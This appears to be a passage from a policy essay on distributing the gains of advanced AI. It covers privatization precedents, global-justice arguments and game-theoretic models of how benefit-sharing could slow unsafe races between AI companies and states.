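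Consumer prices rose about 2,500 percent in 1992, and many families needed cash more than shares in a factory they knew nothing about. Vouchers usually sold for less than $20, which made all of them together worth only about $3 billion. Managers and workers could also buy controlling stakes in their own companies cheaply, and managers often bought out the workers later. In 1995 the state borrowed from banks and pledged shares in some of its best companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks' owners mostly ended up with the shares. One group got 51 percent of the oil company Sibneft for about $100 million. Ten years later the state-controlled gas company Gazprom paid $13 billion for 73 percent of it, although higher oil prices and new investment explain part of the increase. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005) found that 22 business groups accounted for about 40 percent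 of sales in the industries they studied.

*AI 2040*'s epilogue has the same basic design as Russia's voucher privatization, in which people received claims and could then sell them. Critics cite Russia as a warning, but the comparison is only partly fair. People with a guaranteed income would not have to sell their galaxies to buy food. The worst deals in Russia also involved shares that the state had kept, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped them.

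### Shares that cannot be sold

A stricter design would give everyone a share and forbid them to sell it, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. American law already treats some assets this way. Retired people cannot sign away their future Social Security payments, and many trusts stop heirs from selling income they have not yet received.

The Alaska settlement tried this with company shares. Congress at first banned their sale for twenty years. In 1987, before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Equal numbers of shares produced unequal incomes because some regions had oil and others had little of value. The law therefore required the regional corporations to share 70 percent of their timber and mineral revenue with one another. Anyone planning equal shares in AI companies or in space would face the same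 problem of valuing different kinds of assets.

A ban on sales can also hurt the people it protects, such as someone who needs money now for medical treatment. Trammell and Patel suggest a milder rule, a maximum spending rate, which would stop people from using up assets that they and their heirs will always need. People could still change their investments. Even this rule treats adults as unable to manage their own affairs, which critics of such schemes object to.

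### Sharing out resources in stages

Governments could also leave most resources unassigned. *AI 2040*'s supplement suggests releasing 10 percent now and more over centuries. In another version, people would first divide up everything within 1,000 light-years, and later generations would decide about each further shell of the same thickness. The first of these shells has seven times the volume of the initial region, so most decisions would remain open.

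Distributing resources in stages lets people correct mistakes, but it also creates new ways to cheat. If each round gives equal shares to everyone alive, people could copy themselves as digital minds, or have as many children as possible, to collect more. A rule could count all copies as one person, but it could not treat children that way without denying them rights. People who did well in the first round might also use what they gained to win the next.

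Forethought recommends making early agreements explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements in the 1960s. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill writes that the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

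Delay works only if nobody can grab resources in the meantime. Forethought's later essay on colonising space warns that people might race to launch faster and faster probes, using up much of the resources they were competing for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but leaves it unclear how much private companies may take, and American policy is permissive. A short clause in the next treaty could make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

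### Taxing large inheritances

A government could tax wealth when its owners die instead of redistributing it on the first day. Trammell and Patel like this approach because it should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. People tend to care less about what they leave to heirs than about their own future spending, and around half of inherited wealth is money left over because the owner died earlier than planned. Trammell and Patel would also top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

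The table shows the share of a large fortune that an inheritance tax must take to keep the fortune from growing faster than other people's wealth, assuming other people pay no tax. That share depends on how much faster the fortune would otherwise grow.

| How much faster the large fortune grows | Taxed every 30 years | Taxed every 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 26 percent | 63 percent |
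| 2 percent a year | 45 percent | 86 percent |
| 5 percent a year | 77 percent | 99 percent |

Longer lives therefore make the tax much harder to use, and it may never fall due if medicine ends ageing. A government would then need to tax living owners at fixed intervals. Wealth can also go into charitable trusts. American foundations must spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel think this requirement would matter little if returns were many times higher.

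Owners can also invest elsewhere. Suppose a fortune is split evenly between two countries, one raises its tax, and the owner sends all new investment to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the fortune as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At a 100 percent return, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would need strong international coordination, and that full automation would make such coordination harder.

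### Letting anyone buy in

The remaining proposal keeps existing property and tries to spread ownership more widely before the transition. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes one or more AI companies that sell shares to people and governments worldwide. One country might hold up to 20 percent. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, so some shareholders could have a claim on the profits but little control.

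Bostrom argues that investors trust established property law more than any new institution, and that powerful people who own shares will defend everyone's property along with their own. He considers this shareholding model fairer than a government project. The Gini coefficient of world wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the worldwide Gini for those stakes would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of people would have none. This calculation assumes that a national project would share nothing abroad, but his own model gets part of its advantage from taxes that governments would pass on.

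Widespread share buying would make an outcome like Case C less likely, because foreigners would own much of the leading companies. But it could easily produce something like Case A. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. If they owned 2 percent of a fully automated economy producing $1,000 trillion a year, it would pay each of 5 billion people $4,000 a year, a third of what people outside the rich nation get in Case C.

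Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they might have even less under realistic alternatives. Governments, churches and charities could buy shares for them. If the gains were astronomical, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person about ten solar systems by donating 0.1 percent of that wealth. Bostrom does not rely on this, since nobody knows how generous owners or states would be after such a change. He offers the model for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to rethink governance afterwards. The wording of any promise to investors therefore matters, because a pledge to freeze the company's taxes would take away later governments' main way of helping people who had no money to invest. A pledge not to seize the company would still let those governments tax its profits.

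## What people in poorer countries are owed

Most people who own shares when the transition to advanced AI begins will live in rich countries. A rule that respected existing property would therefore leave most people in poorer countries with little, so they would need another basis for a claim on the gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that everyone has such a claim. John Rawls and Thomas Nagel, however, thought that the strongest duties of justice apply only within a country, and Robert Nozick thought that nobody may enforce duties to help.

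### The right to share in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, recognizes everyone's right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the clause because they thought countries needed science in order to develop. The French jurist René Cassin, who helped draft the declaration, regarded science as part of humanity's common heritage. The article also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors and inventors, but it contains no rule for weighing those interests against the right to share in the benefits of science.

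The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made the right binding on countries that ratify it and requires them to take steps to develop and spread science. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it.

Recent UN texts are more specific about AI but no more binding. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution that called on countries to help developing nations gain fair access to AI's benefits. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since called for a global fund for AI. The best-known UN figure for what rich countries should give dates from 1970, when the General Assembly set an aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, which few countries have ever met.

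Pope Leo XIV took a firmer position on property in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching that the Vatican released on 25 May 2026 (Associated Press, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI*, 2026). The encyclical starts from the Catholic principle that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family. People may own things privately, but that right is "always subordinate to the universal destination of goods". Leo applies the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data, and concludes that a few owners may not keep these to themselves without adequate sharing. He also describes development as a right of peoples as well as individuals.

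The encyclical gives no amount or rule for dividing the benefits, and its religious premise will not persuade everyone. But some secular writers have reached a similar conclusion. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race, so those who used it owed everyone else something in return.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think any one of their arguments is decisive. The arguments differ in whom they cover, how long the claim lasts and who has to act.

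| Argument | Whom it covers | Does the claim run out? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and essential goods | People whose basic rights are unmet | Yes, once those rights are met | States first, then whoever is able to help |
| Great benefit at small cost | Everyone who could benefit | No | Anyone who can help cheaply, especially those who control the technology |
| Luck of birthplace | Everyone | Not while unchosen gaps remain | States, or everyone, depending on the theory |
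| Shared stock of knowledge | Contributors, and probably everyone | No | Those who profit from the shared knowledge |
| Unjust global institutions | Everyone who lives under the world economy's rules | Depends on the standard of justice | Rich countries and the system's main beneficiaries first |

The human rights argument is strongest when a technology is the only way to save lives, such as a drug during an epidemic. The need then outweighs the owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes, but they extend the argument to technology that is the best practical way to meet a need, even if it is not the only one. Mobile phones have helped people in low-income countries earn money, get an education and call for help without waiting decades for better institutions. What counts as adequate health care also rises with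 what medicine can do. The claim still ends when everyone's basic rights are met. If states fail to meet them, responsibility can pass to AI companies that are able to help.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin the argument from small cost with act consequentialism, the theory that people must always do whatever has the best results overall. Because many philosophers reject this theory as too demanding, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker principle instead, that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from them. This principle covers any benefit, not only basic needs.

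Building advanced AI is expensive, however, so critics can dispute the claim that sharing it costs little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should weigh the cost against the good that sharing does. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters. If a nurse earning $50,000 could save several lives by giving away $20,000, her sacrifice would be small compared with those lives but still very large for her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave this dispute open.

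The argument from birthplace applies Temkin's idea of unfairness to the whole world. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. The argument doesn't depend on what caused the gap, so historians' disagreements about the causes don't affect it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people should have a claim to technology in particular, even though money could also narrow the gap. They say that access to steam power, electricity and the internet did much to shape people's opportunities, and that governments are not making the cash transfers needed. They have less to say to people who agree that the gap is unfair but deny that anyone has a duty to close it. Their reply, that fairness is a weighty reason in ordinary life, will not convince people who think duties arise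 only from wrongdoing or shared institutions.

The argument from shared knowledge starts with what AI developers inherited, from the logic of Leibniz and Boole to publicly funded research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe science as a practice that spans generations, in which people who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. Sometimes publishing results may be enough. If publication would be dangerous, developers can return the benefit through services instead. The argument also covers people who contribute now, such as rare earth miners, teachers, and taxpayers who fund laboratories. All of them should get something back, and those who contributed more can ask for more.

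Some people, including young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, contribute very little to advanced AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can work out each person's share, so the practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. This is the weakest step in their argument, because even without knowing exact shares, we can be fairly confident that some regions contributed more than others, which could equally justify paying those regions far more. Common ownership of natural resources, as Paine and Leo XIV understand it, would give the islanders and children a direct claim, but this argument works only for people who accept common ownership.

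The last argument is about the rules of the world economy. Like a national government's laws, trade agreements and sanctions involve cooperation on a huge scale, punish those who break the rules, and affect people who never chose to take part. Most people think national laws must be fair to everyone under them, and this argument applies the same standard to global rules. Yet 650 million people are hungry, 150 million children are stunted, and international law lets whoever controls a country sell its minerals, even a dictator who keeps the money. On this argument, rich countries and others who benefit from the system must act first, and other powerful actors must step in if they do not. The claim of people in poorer countries would end once everyone had enough if justice requires only that, but it could continue if justice requires more equality.

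### Unrequested benefits and inventors' rewards

Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes his example of 364 neighbours who find a public address system and take turns, a day each, entertaining the neighbourhood with records and stories. Your turn comes after 138 days, and Nozick thinks you may refuse even if you enjoyed listening. AI companies could likewise argue that they owe nothing for earlier discoveries they never asked for, such as Leibniz's binary arithmetic.

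Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the listener benefits passively, while AI companies collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and build products from it. This difference is real but may not settle the matter. Many scientists published their work for anyone to use, and someone who learns a trade from a free textbook does not normally owe its author a share of their wages. The reply is stronger where companies trained their systems on material whose owners had not agreed to its use.

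Their other reply is that Nozick was objecting to force, and that refusing your turn may be unfair even if the neighbours have no right to make you take it. But this leaves people in poorer countries with a much weaker claim, since a company could decline to share and no government would have the right to tax it to make up the difference. Nozick accepted that consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in his later work that a society may enforce only negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with.

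Inventors can appeal to their effort, their costs and the second paragraph of Article 27. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people and that innovation needs some reward to continue. They reject only the claim to exclusive benefit. A property right gives everyone else a duty to leave the thing alone, and it is hard to explain how one person's work could impose that duty on billions of people who never agreed to it. Luck also helps inventors, as when a stray Petri dish led to the discovery of penicillin.

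They do not settle how much each person should get, or whether the shares should be equal. They list considerations that affect the amount, such as unmet rights, the size of the possible benefit, people's contributions, past injustice and what governments already do, but do not say how to combine them. They do conclude that everyone should get something "significant", which one reader could take to mean a free AI doctor and another a guaranteed income.

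### Whether strong duties stop at the border

Rawls applied his difference principle, which favours the worst-off group, only within a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed eight principles for relations between countries, including respect for independence, treaties and human rights. The eighth is a duty to assist "burdened" societies, which lack the institutions, skills or resources to govern themselves well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), this duty has "a target and a cutoff point". Once every society has decent institutions that work, rich countries no longer have to give this help.

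Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that countries should live with the results of their own decisions. *The Difference Principle*, published by E-International Relations, gives his example of two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises while the other stays pastoral. Rawls thought it unacceptable to later tax the industrialised country and give the money to the pastoral one. The example assumes that both countries chose freely, so it fits less well when a poor country's textile workers lose income because of machines invented elsewhere, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model.

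Rawls's duty of assistance is ambitious, since it covers the health care and education people need to use their rights. But Navin (2013), in *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, points out that Rawls says almost nothing about how much rich countries must sacrifice for it. Navin compares it with the duty of individuals to help one another, which Rawls says no longer applies when helping requires considerable sacrifice. He concludes that Rawls could not require rich countries to change their way of life quickly or radically, even if that would do the most to end poverty. For example, they would not have to accept many more immigrants.

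Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that justice in the distribution of wealth applies only among members of the same state. A government forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so the citizens can demand a justification for the inequalities those laws allow. Foreigners are not in that position. They can ask rich countries to relieve extreme suffering and respect basic rights, but not to narrow the gap in income.

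People attack this view from opposite directions. *Indifference to the World* (2005), published in the libertarian Mises Review, takes Nagel's article as evidence that Rawls's whole theory rests on an unfounded premise. Cosmopolitan philosophers want to extend principles of distributive justice beyond the state. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that world trade is a system of cooperation, so Rawls's difference principle should apply to everyone in it. Thomas Pogge added that nationality is as arbitrary as race or class. Brian Barry replied that trade alone cannot create such strong duties, because prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons without forming a single society.

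Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel take a middle position in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006). They argue that a country cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization, so its rules coerce people much as laws do. But they think global institutions owe people less than a state owes its citizens.

Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, argues that rich countries impose rules that keep others poor, and that their first duty is to stop doing harm. He therefore objects to treating poverty as a matter of assistance. Critics reply that we can't say the rules cause poverty unless we know what would have happened under different rules.

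Simon Caney thinks people can owe each other a fair distribution even if they share no institutions. He imagines two societies, one rich and one poor, that know of each other but have never had contact. A person in one has the same talents and needs as a person in the other but a very different income, and Caney sees no fair reason for the difference. Michael Blake responds by imagining that the lost city of Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world, and that its inhabitants each own a few diamonds that make them richer than everyone else. It seems odd to say that their arrival has made the world unjust and that they must give up their diamonds.

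AI could make the question of contact more important. If a fully automated country no longer needed foreign workers or customers, it might stop trading with most of the world. The arguments from cooperation and trade rules would then weaken just as the income gap became widest. But unlike Atlantis, the country would have built its machines with imported minerals, foreign research and data from all over the world, so the argument from shared knowledge would still apply.

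### The cost of a worldwide floor in Case C

In Case C, the 500 million citizens of the rich nation receive a total of $886 trillion a year. The table shows four possible transfers to the other 9.5 billion people, assuming that total output stays the same.

| Yearly transfer | Share of the rich nation's income | Each rich citizen keeps | Everyone else gets | Who might call it enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
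| None | 0 percent | $1.77 million | $12,000 | Nozick; Nagel, if basic rights are met |
| $6.2 trillion | 0.7 percent | $1.76 million | about $12,650 | A government that follows the UN aid target |
| $171 trillion | 19 percent | $1.43 million | $30,000 | Someone who sets the floor at $30,000 |
| $836 trillion | 94 percent | $100,000 | $100,000 | Someone who rejects all unchosen gaps |

The $30,000 floor costs 27 times as much as the UN target, yet rich citizens would still receive about 48 times as much as everyone else. By Schmidt and Juijn's estimate, life satisfaction would rise by about 0.4 points for each person outside the rich nation and fall by less than 0.1 for each person inside it. The total gain would be about 80 times the total loss. The sacrifice is small if measured against the benefit, though someone who looks at absolute cost, as Miller does, could object that each rich citizen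 loses $342,000 a year. But people left with $1.43 million would hardly have to change how they live, so Navin's limit would not excuse them.

The human rights argument gives less support to the cash payment. In most places today $12,000 a year covers food, shelter and basic schooling, so human rights may not entitle people to the other $18,000. They may still have a claim to medicine. If a treatment that stopped ageing cost $15,000 a year, nobody outside the rich nation could afford it. If medical progress made the treatment part of adequate health care, the rich nation would have to share it, perhaps by letting others manufacture it. That might cost much less than the floor.

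The argument from shared knowledge would justify the floor if outsiders' work, research and data accounted for about a fifth of the rich nation's income. That is plausible, but no one knows how to measure it. Inventors' claims do little to justify the present division, because very few of the rich nation's 500 million citizens invented anything. A child born there receives $1.77 million a year because of where it was born. The citizens could argue more plausibly that their taxes and savings paid for the machines, and ask for a generous return.

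Rawls's theory might require no transfer if the poorer countries governed themselves well. But Rawls also thought inequality between countries was unjust when it damaged relations between them, for example by preventing them from negotiating as equals. The rich nation in Case C has nearly eight times the combined income of everyone else, so it could bribe or threaten almost any government. Rawls could therefore condemn Case C even if nobody in it was poor. A $30,000 floor would not remove this objection, because the rich nation would still have two and a half times the combined income of the rest of the world.

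On Nagel's view, if the rich nation made the other countries part of its own state, it would owe their people a justification for the gap. If it instead left them formally independent but dictated their trade and technology policies, it would owe them only humanitarian help. This is an awkward result, because a powerful country could avoid the stronger duty by never claiming to act in other people's name.

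Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer sceptics about global justice partly by pointing out that today's economy fails even undemanding standards. This is a good reply while hundreds of millions of people are hungry, but it is much weaker in Case C, where nobody is extremely poor. Anyone who wants the $30,000 floor in that case has to defend a more demanding principle, such as fairness between people born in different places.

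The table also assumes that rich citizens would keep paying. If the transfer reduced the rich nation's output by a tenth, the same floor would take 21 percent of its income. A larger risk is that the rich nation's voters could end the payment at any election, since no world government could enforce it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing can keep poorer countries dependent and note that these countries also want control over AI. Leo XIV likewise rejects forms of development that leave whole regions in a subordinate role. Outsiders could instead own 19 percent of the rich nation's machines and companies. That stake would pay about the same $171 trillion a year without a yearly vote, but its owners would still depend on the rich nation's courts to protect it.

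## Testing whether sharing slows races between companies and states

Someone who doesn't believe outsiders have any claim to AI's gains may still want to share them, because sharing could make the transition to advanced AI safer. Safety testing takes time, and a company that expects to go bankrupt if a rival reaches AGI first has a strong reason to skip some of it. That reason is weaker if the company would still receive part of the gains, and the same holds for states.

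### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

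Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company could have a high *e* even towards a rival it likes, if losing would bankrupt it.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to about *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader can choose safety up to that level without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 if enmity is 1, 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and 1 if enmity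 is 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can increase the danger, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent if everybody knows every team's capability. Inspectors who check compliance with a safety agreement could therefore add to the risk, since they may also reveal who is ahead.

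### A worked example

Two equally capable companies each have a 0.9 chance that their system is safe. One of them could cut its testing, which would lower that chance to 0.6 but raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Staying careful is worth

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.9 − 0.45*e*,

and cutting corners is worth

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − *e*) = 0.66 − 0.18*e*.

If the rival stays careful, cutting corners is the better choice only when *e* is above about 0.89. But if the rival has already cut its own testing, a company that stays careful wins only 20 percent of the time, and its position is worth 0.66 − 0.48*e*. Matching the rival gives the company even odds of winning and is worth 0.6 − 0.3*e*, which is better whenever *e* is above one third.

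| Enmity | Rival careful: stay careful | Rival careful: cut corners | Rival cuts corners: stay careful | Rival cuts corners: cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

At an enmity of 0.95 both companies cut corners, and at 0.30 both stay careful. At 0.60 each company does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. A company should then stay careful if it thinks its rival is less than 62 percent likely to cut corners. That threshold is 22 percent at an enmity of 0.8 and 92 percent at 0.4. Sharing the gains lowers enmity, which makes it easier for a company to stay careful when it does not fully trust its rival.

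The example assumes that losers believe the promise. If a reliable promise would lower a company's enmity from 0.95 to 0.6, but the company thinks the winner is only 50 percent likely to pay, its enmity falls to about 0.78. It should then stay careful only if its rival is less than 28 percent likely to cut corners.

The example also assumes that the winner can divide everything the rivals care about. Money would not compensate a founder who wants to decide what AGI does, or a government that fears military domination. Some rivals may even prefer a disaster to the other side's victory, which corresponds to an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model.

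### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. All three would lose everything in a catastrophe at any one of them. One laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. In the model, the laboratories finish the race in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

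When Gan then makes the prize independent of speed, like a lottery, the period lengthens to 55 months and the risk falls to 12 percent. Gan does not model partial sharing, but the same equations apply to it. If the laboratories agreed to split half the prize equally whoever won, the reward for speed would halve.

| How the laboratories divide the prize | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
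|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it all | 18 months | 75 percent |
| They split half of it equally | 29 months | 49 percent |
| They split all of it equally | 55 months | 12 percent |
| They follow a common speed limit that maximises their joint gain | 69 months | 6 percent |

Who receives the money matters too. If the winner gave half the prize to charities that the laboratories did not care about, the reward for speed would fall by only a third.

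These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the contest explains about 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit, compared with 65 percent in the main version. Both shares are averages because the result depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes of racing.

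Rules that cover only safety may achieve less than they appear to. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan does not expect it to slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving faster. When every laboratory in the model raises the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories also put more computing power into research.

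Fear of disaster may slow a race even if nobody shares anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits until the research or its rival catches up.

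People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose each round between a safe option, which moved them one step, and an unsafe option, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency but also risked a setback. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. The loser received none of the prize, so a version that gave the loser a share would test the argument for sharing more directly.

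### Adding a Windfall Clause to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, let the winner of the race give a share τ of the prize to good causes. Companies value such gifts less than profits. The model measures how much less with a "donation enmity" *d*, from 0 if a gift is as good as winning the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Under the clause, enmity between the companies shrinks to

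*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the worked example, enmity is 0.95 and donation enmity is 0.4. A pledge of 11 percent of the prize is enough to keep a company careful if its rival is careful. The pledge has to be about 76 percent to make care the better choice even when the rival cuts corners, so restoring trust takes a much larger pledge than preserving it.

Bova and colleagues assume that there is a single winner, that the prize can be divided, that the winner pays what it pledged, and that no company can earn enormous profits without risking a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no competitor has to worry about being the only one to give money away.

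In the model, companies usually gain by signing the clause before they know who is ahead. The main example has two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, they have nothing to race for and can choose complete safety, so each expects 1 − *d*. Both gain if *d* is below about 0.42. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the risk without a clause is 45 percent, and all of them would sign if *d* were below 0.67.

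Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. They base this on how often the leader would accept some clause at that stage, but the leader might still reject the one it signed. If *d* is 0.4, a full pledge is worth 0.6 to the leader. Without a clause, the leader's payoff equals its own safety level, Δ/*e*, which is higher than 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. In the two-company example, the lead is that large 72 percent of the time.

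In most of those cases, the leader is so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway, so cancelling the clause would not reduce safety, but the good causes would lose all the money. In the remaining cases, the leader would accept a smaller pledge. This need not matter much to someone who wants a Windfall Clause only to slow the race, but someone who wants it for fairness needs a clause that the leader cannot leave, because the leader is most likely to want to leave when it has the most to share.

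### Why a state might join an agreement

Governments can use benefits in similar ways. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that leading AI states could offer access to AI only to countries that join a safety agreement. They could also promise part of the gains to countries that might otherwise start risky projects of their own.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states get −*C*, where *C* can be larger than 1. On the scale of the earlier race model, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). A state can therefore have low enmity because it would share in a rival's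 gains or because it is very afraid of a catastrophe.

The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Under these formulas, with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning will pause at any *C* if its rival also pauses. The rival will pause only if *C* is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If sharing lowers *W* from 1 to 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8. An offer of benefits should therefore go first to the state that is behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts China about seven months behind the United States.

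Other recent proposals differ in what they offer:

- A proposal published by LawAI, a legal research institute, would have the United States and China build one base model in a joint laboratory, adapt it separately to each country's values, and split the computing power for running it about equally.
- In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the main reason to take part is access to advanced chips.
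- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would also give people time to distribute AI's benefits.
- MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that relies mainly on a shared fear of extinction. It would ban superintelligence outright.

All of these except the last give governments something to gain as well as something to fear. But Dennis and colleagues point out that poorer countries have reason to doubt promises of such gains, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. Governments may also be least willing to share AI when it gives them the greatest strategic advantage.

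### What nuclear sharing achieved

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger. The idea behind this "Atoms for Peace" speech became part of the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes the speech as a model for American AI policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain that scholars now propose to copy. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and work towards disarmament.

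Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Shared technology does not fully explain the low number, because many countries also relied on American protection or feared sanctions.

There is also evidence that civilian nuclear help spread weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a civilian reactor supplied by Canada. The Soviet Union trained North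 Korean scientists.

Hymans (2011), by contrast, argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often have held back developing countries' weapons efforts. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) explains the small number of weapons states partly by precautions taken by worried governments. Countries that sought help may also have been more interested in weapons from the start, which would make the help look more dangerous than it was.

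In another study, Fuhrmann found that governments gave nuclear help to strengthen allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, to support other democracies. Countries that share AI for similar reasons may exclude the rivals whose cooperation matters most and reward friendly countries that ignore safety rules.

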